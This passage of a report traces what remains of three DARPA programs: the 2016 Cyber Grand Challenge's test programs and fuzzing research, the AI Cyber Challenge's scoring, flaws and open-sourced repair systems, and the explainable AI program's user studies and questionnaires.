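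The qualifier avoided this problem because the organizers ran the authors' proofs against every repaired program and gave a zero to any repair that stopped none of them. They dropped this test from the final because they expected the proofs to stop working once teams began changing the programs. Price and colleagues later wrote that keeping the proofs might have encouraged more patching and better shown what the systems could do. The final's ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well each system could repair software. The qualifier's scores are better evidence because they rest on flaws the organizers knew were there.

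### What can still be downloaded and run

MIT Lincoln Laboratory keeps the contest's archive. The archive holds 250 programs, including those written for practice, with their source code, compiled versions, tests and proofs. It also holds every patch, filter and attack that the finalists submitted. The laboratory's page *Cyber Grand Challenge* offers all of this free for research or for holding similar events. DARPA also left 26 code repositories on GitHub.

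Nobody can rerun the final exactly from this material. Stortz pointed out in *Re: DARPA CGC Recap* (2017) that the release lacked the core of the operating system used in the final and the code that measured performance. Eagle replied in the same mailing-list discussion, *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017), that most of the successful attacks would still work on the public virtual machines. Some would not, because they depended on the identification codes of the processors used in the final. On the scale from the first section, the archive is available, the attacks are mostly still runnable, and the performance scoring is neither available nor runnable.

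DECREE has not lasted as well as the programs written for it. Its public source code is a modified version of Linux 3.13, from January 2014. The virtual machines may well still start, but hardly anyone has a reason to maintain an operating system whose only programs come from a single contest that has ended.

Two interns at the security company Trail of Bits moved the programs off DECREE by rewriting its seven system calls using ordinary functions, so the programs could run on Linux, macOS and Windows. The company announced the port just before the final in *Your tool works better than mine?*, arguing that the programs might be the most useful thing the contest produced.

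The port's instructions cover a version of macOS from 2018, so someone was still updating it two years after the contest. It builds 32-bit programs by default, which Apple stopped supporting in 2019. It also has a 64-bit option, but its developers tested that only on Linux, and some of the programs never built at all. The port therefore counts as still runnable on Linux but doubtful on a current Mac.

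GrammaTech, a software company that had reached the final with the University of Virginia, made its own version, which combined the programs with DARPA's testing tools and built them for three kinds of processor, including one common in phones. The company evidently did this for its own use, because the instructions refer to ready-made tests in a folder that seems to exist only on GrammaTech's computers. Outsiders have to generate the tests themselves.

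GrammaTech also notes in its instructions that many programs come with two sets of test specifications, labeled "for testing" and "for release", and that the difference is unclear. The labels suggest that DARPA held one set back during the qualifier. If so, even GrammaTech, a finalist with both sets of files, no longer knew which tests had been hidden.

The live format was used once more, the day after the machines' final, when the human teams at DEF CON began their own contest. It used the same rules and scoring interface, with DECREE programs, so that Mayhem could take part. The organizers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), were confident that technology from the contest would become "a fixture" of hacking competitions. The format reached the top level of survival that weekend, since everyone who wanted to play had to use it. Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points to the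 winner's 113,555. In 2017 the same organizers switched to a processor they had designed themselves, which could not run DECREE programs.

### Driller and the research that followed

The programs were used longest in research on fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzing is fast, but it gets stuck when a program requires one exact value. If the program continues only after receiving a particular 32-bit number, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries.

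Symbolic execution deals with this by treating the input as an unknown and solving for the value that satisfies the check. But every branch in a program can double the number of paths to follow, so the analysis soon runs out of time or memory.

Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, in *Driller*, combined the two. Their tool fuzzes a program until it stops making progress, then uses symbolic execution to get past the obstacle and returns to fuzzing. They tested it on 126 of the qualifier's 131 programs, leaving out five that consist of several programs talking to each other. Each method had up to 24 hours per program:

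| Method | Programs crashed, out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
| Fuzzing alone | 68 |
| Driller | 77 |

Fuzzing got stuck on 41 programs. Symbolic execution got further in 13 of them, which led to the nine extra crashes. The gain is small but easy to interpret, because the researchers ran all three methods on the same programs and replayed every crash with DARPA's own tools.

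Driller also crashed as many programs as the qualifier's top-scoring team. Stephens and colleagues warned against reading much into this, because they had more time to prepare than the team did. Several of them belonged to Shellphish, which had built an early version of the method for the qualifier.

In 2018 Insu Yun and colleagues reported that their tool QSYM outperformed Driller on 104 of the same 126 programs. Yun had also been in the final, as a member of the team disekt, according to DARPA's *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*. Finalists thus did much of the early reuse, but others used the programs too. In 2020 Sebastian Poeplau and Aurélien Francillon, of the French research institute Eurecom, used them to compare their tool SymCC with older ones. The programs therefore reached the fourth level, used for new results, and were still there four years after the final.

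Fuzzing researchers made limited use of the contest's programs. George Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 fuzzing papers in 2018 and found that four fuzzers from the previous two years had used them. Driller's developers tested it on 126 of the programs, VUzzer's on 63 and Steelix's on 17. Nobody had taken over DARPA's role of deciding which programs counted, and with such different selections, they no longer worked as a common task. Each team may have chosen programs that suited its own method.

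### Small programs with known flaws

The main objection to the set is that its programs are too small and artificial to represent real software. Price and colleagues write that the programs were much smaller than most real network services. Some used so little memory that a patch needing one more page could reduce availability to zero. To make the programs less sensitive, the organizers padded them with a PDF file and some pointless arithmetic on its contents. Some teams found and removed the padding, then used the freed resources for general defenses that DARPA had meant to penalize.

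DARPA also asked specifically for errors in handling memory, so the set is of little use for measuring a tool's ability to find other flaws, such as a mistake in checking passwords. The programs' writers planted flaws that ranged from easy to hard for analysis tools to find, whereas flaws in ordinary software are accidental.

Trail of Bits defended the set by arguing that measurement needs known answers. If a tool finds five bugs in a web browser, nobody can say how many it missed. With planted flaws, a tester can count the misses. The proofs also show whether a patch fixes a flaw, and the functional tests show whether it breaks anything else.

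According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the finalists' systems also found and fixed flaws that nobody had planted. The company was therefore overconfident in having "very high confidence" that all the bugs in the programs were known. A tester can count how many planted flaws a tool misses, but can't assume that anything else the tool reports is a false alarm.

The defense also doesn't show that a tool that does well on these programs will do well elsewhere. QSYM was also tested on real software, where it found 13 new bugs in eight programs. Those bugs are better evidence of usefulness than the 104 wins over Driller, though they don't show how many bugs QSYM missed.

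Klees and colleagues called for an independently defined set of test programs that all fuzzing researchers could share. Two attempts to build one appeared in 2020. Google's FuzzBench runs fuzzers on real open-source projects and at first compared them mainly by how much of the code they reached, which requires no list of bugs. But a fuzzer can run a faulty line many times without triggering the fault.

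Magma, by Ahmad Hazimeh, Adrian Herrera and Mathias Payer, tests fuzzers on real programs with known flaws, rather than on artificial programs. Its developers took bugs that programmers had fixed in widely used software, such as the image library libpng, and put them back into newer versions. They added a small check at each bug that records whether a fuzzer reached it and whether the conditions for triggering it were met.

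In return, Magma offers less certainty that its bugs can be triggered. The contest's challenge writers had to prove that every planted flaw worked. In Magma, later changes to a program may have made an old bug impossible to trigger, and for some bugs nobody had an input that would prove otherwise. If no fuzzer triggers such a bug, it may be very hard to find or may no longer be there. DARPA also moved to real software in its successor contest, held from 2023 to 2025, for which it planted artificial flaws in existing projects.

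## What remained of the AI Cyber Challenge?

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a DARPA contest from 2023 to 2025 for cyber reasoning systems that use AI models. The systems worked on the source code of real open-source software, such as the download tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark, whereas the 2016 contest used small programs written for the occasion. DARPA ran AIxCC with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. The company Kudu Dynamics organized it.

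### Seven systems and 63 flaws

Forty-two teams entered, and seven got through the semifinal in August 2024. The scored round of the final opened on June 26, 2025, and DARPA announced the winners at DEF CON that August. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems ran without human help for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models. The organizers sent out 53 challenges, each made from a real project, and counted 48 toward the score. Those 48 contained 63 known flaws, nearly all planted.

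In 16 of the scored challenges, a system had to search a whole project for flaws. In the other 32, it received a code change, as if a programmer had just submitted it, and had to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed.

Zhang and colleagues worked from the organizers' complete records, but they had ties to the competition. They include staff of Kudu Dynamics and members of three competing teams, one of which, Team Atlanta, won.

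Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). These rates, 86% and 68%, were up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal, although the tasks had changed and AI models had improved. DARPA, which set the test, first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it to 63. Team Atlanta won $4 million. Trail of Bits, the company that had ported the 2016 programs to ordinary computers, won $3 million, and the security company Theori won $1.5 million.

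### How the points worked

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) lists four ways to score:

- A proof, meaning an input that causes a crash, earned up to 2 points.
- A patch that removed a flaw and broke nothing else earned up to 6.
- Organizers also sent out bug reports, some of them false. A system earned up to 1 point for judging a report correctly.
- A bundle linked a proof, a patch and a report that concerned the same flaw. It earned up to 7 points, but a wrong link turned its value negative.

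Zhang and colleagues say the weights reflect how much of a developer's time each item saves, or wastes if it is wrong. A proof only shows that a problem exists, while a patch fixes it.

Proofs, patches and assessments lost value steadily until they were worth half at the deadline:

Time factor = 0.5 + time left / (2 × total time)

For an assessment, the clock started when the organizers sent the report. A bundle of a proof and a patch earned half their combined value, plus 3 points if it also included the matching report. DARPA then multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy multiplier:

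Accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate. A system lost about 6% of its points at 50% accuracy, about 13% at 40%, and about 32% at 25%.

Suppose a challenge lasts 12 hours. A system sends a proof after three hours, which earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points, and a good patch after six, which earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. Bundling them adds half of their combined 6.25 points, or 3.125, for a total of 9.375. The table shows what happens if the system also sends bad patches.

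| What the system sends | Points before multiplier | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, good patch and bundle | 9.375 | 3 of 3 | 9.38 |
| The same, plus three useless patches | 9.375 | 3 of 6 | 8.79 |
| The same, plus nine useless patches | 9.375 | 3 of 12 | 6.41 |
| Proof alone | 1.75 | 1 of 1 | 1.75 |
| Proof, a patch that doesn't stop the crash, and a bundle of the two | 0.875 | 1 of 3 | 0.70 |

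The bundle in the last row is wrong and subtracts half the value of the proof, so the system would have done better to submit only the proof.

The multiplier otherwise penalized inaccuracy lightly. A system could send one useless patch for every good submission and lose only 6% of its score, though a volunteer maintaining the software would have had to read them all. The multiplier still decided second place. Theori lost 16.3 points to it, partly because only 32% of its patches were accurate, and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

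### What the semifinal got wrong

In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only if it had also found its own proof of the flaw. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) describes this rule in an early draft. The rule disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them.

For the final, DARPA accepted patches without a proof of the flaw. It tested each patch against every known proof of the same flaw, including those from rival teams and the organizers, and the patch had to stop them all. Trail of Bits points out in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) that this rewards fixing the cause of a flaw over filtering out one input. The 2016 final had no such test.

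Patches can pass every automated check and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI agents the proofs for the final's flaws and asked them to write patches. They then manually reviewed the patches that had passed all the checks and found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some, for example, put an arbitrary limit on an endless loop without fixing its cause. Among the more accurate finalists, 16% to 21% of patches were wrong.

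The semifinal's other mistake was that each software project had to be adapted separately for the contest, which took a lot of engineering. For the final, the organizers switched to OSS-Fuzz, an existing format for building and testing open-source projects. They also replaced the semifinal's restricted environment with cloud accounts that the teams managed themselves. This gave the teams more freedom, but it probably contributed to the trouble outsiders later had in running their systems.

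### Three rehearsals

Before the scored round, DARPA held three rehearsals, on April 1, May 6 and June 5, 2025. All finalists had to take part, but the results did not count. The organizers checked that each system could exchange data with their software. Afterward, each team got its own system's records so it could fix problems. The rehearsals used separate challenges, so the teams could practice without seeing the scored ones.

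The rehearsals also gave the organizers practice. DARPA issued a revised scoring guide on June 6, the day after the last rehearsal opened. The guide had clearer rules on duplicate submissions and a new section on choosing which of a team's patches to score.

Several systems broke down despite the rehearsals. The Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which is probably why the Trail of Bits and Theori systems stopped scoring partway through. Another team's system, Lacrosse, ran out of memory on the machine that scheduled its work. The team 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a fault in its submission software. Lack of money did not cause these failures, since the organizers' AIxCC results slides put total spending at $359,000, against budgets that add up to $945,000.

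Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system using only standard techniques could have finished in the top three if it had kept running reliably. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which team had the best methods. The records aren't enough to determine this either, because the organizers designed the logging for live monitoring and scoring, and the teams chose which logs to upload.

### Why the organizers wrote new flaws

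The organizers wrote most of the flaws themselves, using old ones as inspiration. Public databases hold thousands of old flaws in open-source software, along with their fixes, but an AI model may have been trained on these, so a test built on them would partly measure its memory. DARPA also barred teams from comparing the challenge code with their own copy of the project, which would have revealed where the organizers had made changes.

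New flaws can be unrealistic, however. A few in the final were backdoors labeled with the word "flag", as in hacking competitions, and the right patch was to delete them. Many were also easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the challenges under laboratory conditions and found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, which is better evidence that they work on real software. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste reports 27, all of which engineers reproduced. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a nonprofit that helped report the flaws to the projects' maintainers.

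A reproducible crash was not always a security problem. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, don't treat errors that occur when the library processes a file as vulnerabilities, because its documentation tells users to expect them. Scoring by crashes can therefore give credit for findings that a maintainer would reject.

### Why outsiders could not run the systems

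Teams that accepted prize money had to publish their systems as open source, and all seven did. In March 2026, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, examined the published code and found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". They described three barriers:

1. **Duplicated infrastructure.** Every team had built its own software for tracking spending on AI models, testing patches and moving files between components. Each would have to keep its version up to date as cloud services and AI models changed.
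2. **Dependence on the cloud.** All seven systems targeted the contest's Microsoft Azure environment, which had since shut down. The winner, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage.
3. **Systems in one piece.** Nobody could take the bug finder from one system and combine it with the patch writer from another without rebuilding one of them.

The table by Chin, Kim and colleagues is less bleak than their summary, since it shows that three teams had released versions that run on a single machine and a fourth had published instructions for running its system locally. In a workshop version from August 2026, they applied the summary's verdict to "the majority" of the systems (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

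Chin and colleagues, most of whom belong to Team Atlanta, also presented a remedy, a framework called OSS-CRS that runs cyber reasoning systems on an ordinary computer. The user names a project, chooses which systems to run, and sets limits on processors, memory and spending on AI models. The framework then prepares the systems, compiles the project and starts the search for flaws. The systems share their findings through a common folder, so one can write a patch for a flaw that another found.

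To test the framework, they moved three bug-finding parts of Atlantis into it. The hardest part to move took a little over four person-days and the easiest about one. They left out some components, including one that had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest. On a single machine, with up to 24 hours and $50 of model credits per project, the parts found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them serious. At the time of writing, maintainers had fixed three of the ten and confirmed a fourth, and the other six were awaiting a response.

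The result shows that at least one system could work without the contest's cloud. It is weaker evidence that other people could adapt the other systems in the same way, because Team Atlanta was adapting its own code.

### What OSS-Fuzz contributed

OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects. Chin (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, a slide presentation, lists what a project supplies:

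- a recipe for a container in which to build the software
- a script that compiles it
- one or more fuzzing harnesses, which are small programs that pass test inputs to the project's code
- optionally, a script that runs the project's own tests

The OSS-Fuzz format gave every team in the contest the same way to build a challenge and reproduce a crash. The format remained useful afterward because a system that can read it can work on any project in OSS-Fuzz. Unlike DECREE, the operating system of the 2016 contest, OSS-Fuzz already had users. Google and the project maintainers kept using it for their own purposes after DARPA left.

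The format also limited what the competition tested. A system got credit for a flaw only if an input sent through a harness could make the program crash. The organizers included five challenges without harnesses but did not score them. Projects outside OSS-Fuzz still need someone to write harnesses before OSS-CRS can search them.

### The move to the Open Source Security Foundation

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, advised the organizers during the contest. It stayed away from the competitors until the final was over, according to OpenSSF's *Cyber Reasoning Systems* (2026), a podcast transcript. It then set up a group where the competitors could work together.

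The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) took in OSS-CRS in April 2026. In *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, Diecks (2026) describes OpenSSF as a neutral home where contributors can improve the software together. In May, the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members* (2026) listed OSS-CRS among the projects in OpenSSF's sandbox. OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain, which finished fourth in the challenge, and has accepted a third tool.

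Development continued after the move. OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) for May describe a new function that groups crashes with the same cause before another system tries to fix them. In June the OpenSSF group discussed support for systems that write their own fuzzing harnesses, which could make it possible to test more software.

Woeste reports that Team Atlanta has used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects. Maintainers had fixed nine of these vulnerabilities and confirmed eight more. The FuzzingBrain team has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, with 43 confirmed and 36 fixed. These figures show that both tools are in use, but they don't include the number of false reports that maintainers also had to read.

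The foundation's group has discussed how to approach maintainers, some of whom found it too aggressive for a team to introduce itself with a patch. Members suggested first opening a report that explains the problem and how it was found, with the patch attached.

DARPA and ARPA-H helped pay for this transition by offering the teams another $1.4 million to use their technology in real software. DARPA's calls for proposals for its robustness and explainability programs had made no comparable provision for upkeep. It is unclear how much of the work will continue once the teams have collected this money.

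### What survives, part by part

Using the levels from the first section, the parts of the contest stood as follows in 2026:

| Part | Level of survival |
|---|---|
| Challenges | Used for new results |
| Points formula | Available |
| Testing a patch against several proofs | Used for new results |
| The contest's infrastructure code | Available |
| CRUMBS, a planned benchmark for AI models | Not yet available as of March |
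| Competing systems | All available, two still active in May, and parts of the winner used for new results |

The competition's challenges are now part of CRSBench, a test suite for OSS-CRS that also includes challenges written by Team Atlanta. OpenSSF's *CRSBench* gives its size as 315 vulnerabilities in 124 projects. Users have to request access and promise not to train language models on the data. The files contain marker strings that can reveal whether a model was trained on them. CRSBench stores the answers separately so that testers can download the challenges without them.

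In OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results*, five AI coding agents worked on 51 flaws from the final. The best, Anthropic's Claude Code with the Opus 4.6 model, found 47 and fixed 42 of them at least once in three tries. The model cost an average of $9.52 per try. In the final itself, the seven finalists together had patched 43 of 63 flaws.

The comparison somewhat favors the newer agent because it had three tries and did not have to keep a large system running for six days, and its model may have been trained on the challenges after the contest. But only four of the 51 flaws are left to find, so this part of the test is no longer useful for distinguishing the best systems.

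CRSBench also tests each patch against several proofs, as DARPA did in the final, but it reports success rates and costs instead of DARPA's points. The 2026 edition of CSAW's *Cyber Reasoning Challenge*, a student contest with a first prize of $600, also uses simpler scoring. It keeps DARPA's two kinds of challenge, whole projects and single changes, and runs them on Team Atlanta's evaluation software.

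AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* offers the code that received the teams' submissions and the code that calculated the scores. Researchers can study both, but the cloud environment they ran in no longer exists, and OSS-CRS now serves much of their purpose.

The archive also names the Cyber Reasoning Unified Model Benchmark System, or CRUMBS. In August 2025, DARPA promised to release the remaining contest data "in the coming weeks". In March 2026, AIxCC's *Data Explorer* still read "Coming soon", because the organizers had not finished reporting flaws to the affected projects. Unlike the flaws from 2016, these are in software that people use, so publishing them too early could help attackers.

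Chin's slides from May 2026 mark two of the seven competing systems as archived, three as inactive and two as active. Atlantis, the most successful of the seven, still has no complete version that runs outside the contest's cloud, so outsiders can use only the parts that its builders moved to OSS-CRS.

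## What remained of the explainable AI program?

DARPA's explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, paid teams to build AI systems that could explain their outputs to users. An explanation works only if somebody understands the system better afterward, so there is no proof of success like the crash that showed a system had found a flaw in the AI Cyber Challenge. Testing an explanation therefore takes human volunteers, and the results can depend on who they are and what they are trying to do.

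### Eleven teams and a plan for two common problems

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by David Gunning and David Aha, describes how the work was divided. Gunning managed the program, and Aha led the evaluation at the Naval Research Laboratory. Eleven teams built systems. Some systems highlighted the parts of an image that influenced a decision, some produced written reasons, and one picked out the training examples that best accounted for the result. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and advised the others on how to measure it.

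DARPA's 2016 plan was to test the systems in two areas. In data analysis, a system would pick out interesting items from a mass of photos, video and text, and an analyst would decide which to pursue. In autonomy, a system would control a simulated vehicle such as a drone, and an operator would decide when to rely on it. For the first 18 months, each team would work on its own problems while the evaluator prepared common ones. All the teams would then work on the common problems for the remaining 30 months.

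The evaluator was also to test ordinary machine learning systems as a baseline. DARPA asked bidders to suggest problems that might grow into an open, international competition. The TREC search tests became roughly that after NIST opened them to outsiders.

### Why the common test disappeared

The second phase is called "Comparative Evaluations" in the 2016 schedule and "Government Evaluations" in the 2019 article by Gunning and Aha. In the 2019 version, the developers and the evaluator choose the problems together. In the end, each team designed its own user studies.

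The teams' projects were probably too different to share a single problem. The Palo Alto Research Center was explaining the flights of simulated drones, Raytheon BBN was answering questions about pictures, and Texas A&M was working with news sites and social media. Putting everyone on one problem would have forced several teams to rebuild much of their work. DARPA had wanted this variety because the program was meant to give future developers a range of techniques to choose from. It had also warned bidders that the common problems would depend on which proposals won.

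The evaluator did standardize the structure of the experiments. With help from the psychology team, the Naval Research Laboratory wrote a template with four conditions:

- The system gives no explanations.
- The system explains everything it does.
- The system gives partial explanations, to show which parts matter.
- Users work with one of the best existing systems that cannot explain itself.

The first two conditions use the same AI, so any difference between them comes from the explanations. The last condition shows whether a team had made its AI worse at the job to make it explainable.

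### Grading the studies instead of the systems

The evaluator also graded the design of each study, using what it called the Explanation Scoring System, which covered eight elements. Gunning, Eric Vorm, Jennifer Yunyan Wang and Matt Turek described the system in a 2021 retrospective on the program.

The table applies them to an invented study in which customs officers decide which shipping containers to open, with help from an AI that reads X-ray scans and outlines the shapes its recommendation is based on. The questions are also invented, but are the kind a reviewer would ask.

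| Element | In this study | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Sort 40 scans into "open" and "let through" | Is it hard enough for an explanation to help? |
| Domain | Customs inspection | Do the scans resemble those from a real port? |
| Explanations | Outlines around suspicious shapes | Do the outlines show what the AI really relied on? |
| Explanation interface | A button turns the outlines on and off | Can officers use it after a short introduction? |
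| Users | 60 customs officers, half of them with outlines | If the team uses students instead, will they behave like officers? |
| Hypothesis | Officers with outlines overrule more of the AI's mistakes | Did the team write this down before the study? |
| Data collection | Decisions, times and a questionnaire | Does the software also record changes of mind? |
| Analysis | Compare how many mistakes each group overruled | Are 60 people enough to detect a useful difference? |

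A high score meant that the study was sound, even if it found that the explanations were useless. The scores could not show which of the eleven systems gave the best explanations, because two excellent studies might have different users doing different tasks.

The explainable AI program's evaluator was less independent than NIST is in its face recognition tests, where NIST holds the images and runs the software. The evaluator could object to a bad plan, but each team chose the task and tested the system it had built.

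### What 12,700 people showed

The teams' studies had about 12,700 participants. Researchers supervised roughly 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The others did the experiments alone, typically on websites that pay people for small tasks.

Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved the users' work only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading them could cancel out the benefit. They were most useful when the AI was wrong. Their measured effect could also change over time, so a single short session might give a misleading result.

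A retrospective by people who had run and evaluated the program concluded that a study usually needs several kinds of measures, and that the best teams combined computer scientists with specialists in psychology or interface design. They did not think the program had settled how to measure explanations, because developers still needed measures that were well established and easy to apply. Since they were assessing their own program, this admission is more convincing than their praise.

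### Finding an AI's mistakes with an army procedure

*From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes the series of Oregon State University studies that show how these results came about.

In the first study, 124 people watched an AI play a simple game in which a tank attacks one of four areas. One group got no explanations. A second saw maps of what the AI focused on, a third saw bars showing the reward it expected from each move, and a fourth saw both. When participants later described how the AI worked, only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group with no explanations. When participants predicted the AI's next move, the bars helped more than the maps, but success in every group varied widely over the 14 decisions.

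The researchers came to think that people needed a procedure for using explanations. They adapted the after-action review, which the U.S. Army has used since the 1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises. In their version, After-Action Review for AI, a user predicts what the AI will do, watches it, and then says what happened, why it happened and what the AI should have done differently. The user repeats this for each decision under review.

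In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna, Dodge and colleagues tested the procedure on 65 people who knew strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. They randomly assigned 33 to use the review procedure and 32 to work without it. Everyone watched the same AI lose a game based on StarCraft 2 and saw the same explanation, a diagram showing the moves the AI had considered, what it expected to follow, and its estimated chance of winning.

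The diagram contained ten known bugs. In one, the AI expected two soldiers of a certain type to appear in a single round, although it had counted only one building that could produce them. The bugs had occurred naturally, but the researchers exaggerated those that were too small to notice.

| Average per person | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten bugs found) | 23% | 8% |
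| Precision (share of reports that were real bugs) | 18% | 12% |

All three differences are statistically significant, though the difference in precision only barely is. Khanna and colleagues also write that people using the review were almost six times as likely to find any given bug. That figure is an odds ratio, which overstates how much more likely they were. If 40% of one group and 10% of another find a bug, the first group is four times as likely to find it, but the odds ratio is six. The recall figures suggest that people using the review were about three times as likely to find a bug.

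Tripling the number of bugs found is a large gain for people with no training in AI, although even with the review they missed more than three-quarters of the bugs. The cause of the gain is less clear. The review group answered more questions, could label the problems they found, and had to finish one row of the diagram before starting the next. Any of these might have made them more thorough. Since both groups saw the explanation, the experiment did not test whether the explanation itself was any good.

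### The questionnaire that spread

The psychology team's work spread most widely, especially a short questionnaire called the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes how the researchers made it. They wrote nine statements, such as that an explanation has sufficient detail, and asked 35 people at a DARPA program meeting whether each was essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped a statement about irrelevant details because many people found it confusing.

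Hoffman and colleagues then checked whether the scale distinguished good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30. The researchers concluded that the scale was valid, but the evidence was weak. The difference missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, even though it should have been easy to detect, since the researchers had deliberately put errors and irrelevant details into the bad explanations.

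The team published a revised version in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). It has seven statements, which users rate from 1 to 5. The article also contains a checklist for judging an explanation before any user sees it, which somebody other than the system's builders should fill in. A guide compares eleven ways to find out what users have understood, such as asking them to predict the system's next output. The journal's website has counted 172 citations. Many of those may be passing mentions, but recent studies show that people do use the scale:

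- Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, gave it to 20 people who were trying out explanations in a machine learning tool for non-programmers. Beginners tended to rate the explanations higher than experts did.
- *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (2025) used two adjusted versions with 12 people, to compare explanations written by teachers with those of a language model.
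- For *MetaExplainer* (2025), researchers went through the psychology team's measures and chose trust, satisfaction and curiosity for a study with 20 people.

The questionnaire rates as "used for new results" on the scale from the first section. It is free and takes a few minutes to fill in. But researchers adjust it to suit each study, so scores from different papers can't be compared.

The evaluator's Explanation Scoring System does not seem to have spread in the same way. Readers could easily think it had, because Abarca and colleagues abbreviate the satisfaction scale as "ESS", which are also the scoring system's initials. The eight elements can still be found in the retrospective, but research teams no longer have to satisfy an evaluator before they start a study.

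### Satisfied users who have learned nothing

A more basic worry is that people may be satisfied with an explanation that tells them nothing. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with 189 people who had to choose the best age for someone to start drawing Social Security, the U.S. public pension. During practice, one group received useful explanations, another received text that only sounded like an explanation, and a third received neither. All three groups then took a test without help.

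People who received useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who received empty ones, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. Shymanski and colleagues adapted their questions from the psychology team's list, so this is not a direct test of the original scale, but it's hard to see why the original would do much better.

Compared with no explanation, the useful explanations raised the bonuses people earned for accuracy, but the reduction in average error was not statistically significant. In a related experiment, reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), useful and empty explanations again produced similar satisfaction. This time, however, the empty ones were not significantly more satisfying than none, so the ratings may have been too crude to detect much difference.

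In *Measures for explainable AI*, the psychology team warned that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is patchy or wrong. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) similarly argues that a good explanation should increase trust only when the system deserves it. The team therefore recommended measuring understanding and performance as well. Those measures take more work because someone has to design a task and know the right answers. A researcher who uses only the questionnaire avoids that work but also skips the measures that would expose an empty explanation.

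### The toolkit

DARPA also funded the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), which combines a searchable collection of the teams' contributions with a common software framework. The collection groups the contributions by the program's two areas, data analysis and autonomy, and each item keeps the license its contributor chose.

The items vary in how reusable they are. XAITK's *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)* presents Oregon State's tool through a demonstration video and notes that the interface works only with the custom StarCraft game. The procedure is easy to reuse because it consists of a few questions, which fit on index cards in the earliest trial. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes how the toolkit continued in a Pentagon testing program.

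The psychology team also left a method for comparing how different systems help users work out an explanation for themselves, published in *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems* (Klein, Hoffman and Mueller, 2021). The method describes the kind of support a system gives, so it could be applied to all eleven systems without giving them the same task.

### Should DARPA have kept the common test?

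The explainable AI program left no benchmark. A new search engine can be run on an old TREC collection and its results compared with earlier ones, but researchers testing a new kind of explanation have to invent a task, recruit people and choose the questions, and then have very few earlier results to compare theirs with. Shymanski and colleagues note that the field still has no agreed standard for evaluating explanations. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a meeting held in 2025, four years after the program ended, at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science center. Researchers met there to work on reusable experiments and standardized metrics, much of which DARPA had planned to produce by 2021.

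The argument against a single shared score is that it might have measured the wrong thing. If DARPA had ranked the systems by user satisfaction, a team could have done well with fluent but empty explanations. The Oregon State results show that choosing another measure would not have solved the problem, because how much the maps and bars helped depended on whether people had to describe the AI or predict it. A flawed test can also last a long time once everybody uses it, as DARPA's intrusion detection data did.

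That is a good argument against a single satisfaction score, but a weaker one against a common task. The bug hunt by Khanna and colleagues already had the main parts of such a task: a fixed AI, a list of its known mistakes, and a count of how many of those mistakes people found. The evaluator could have given the same AI and list to all six teams working on autonomy and reported several measures side by side.

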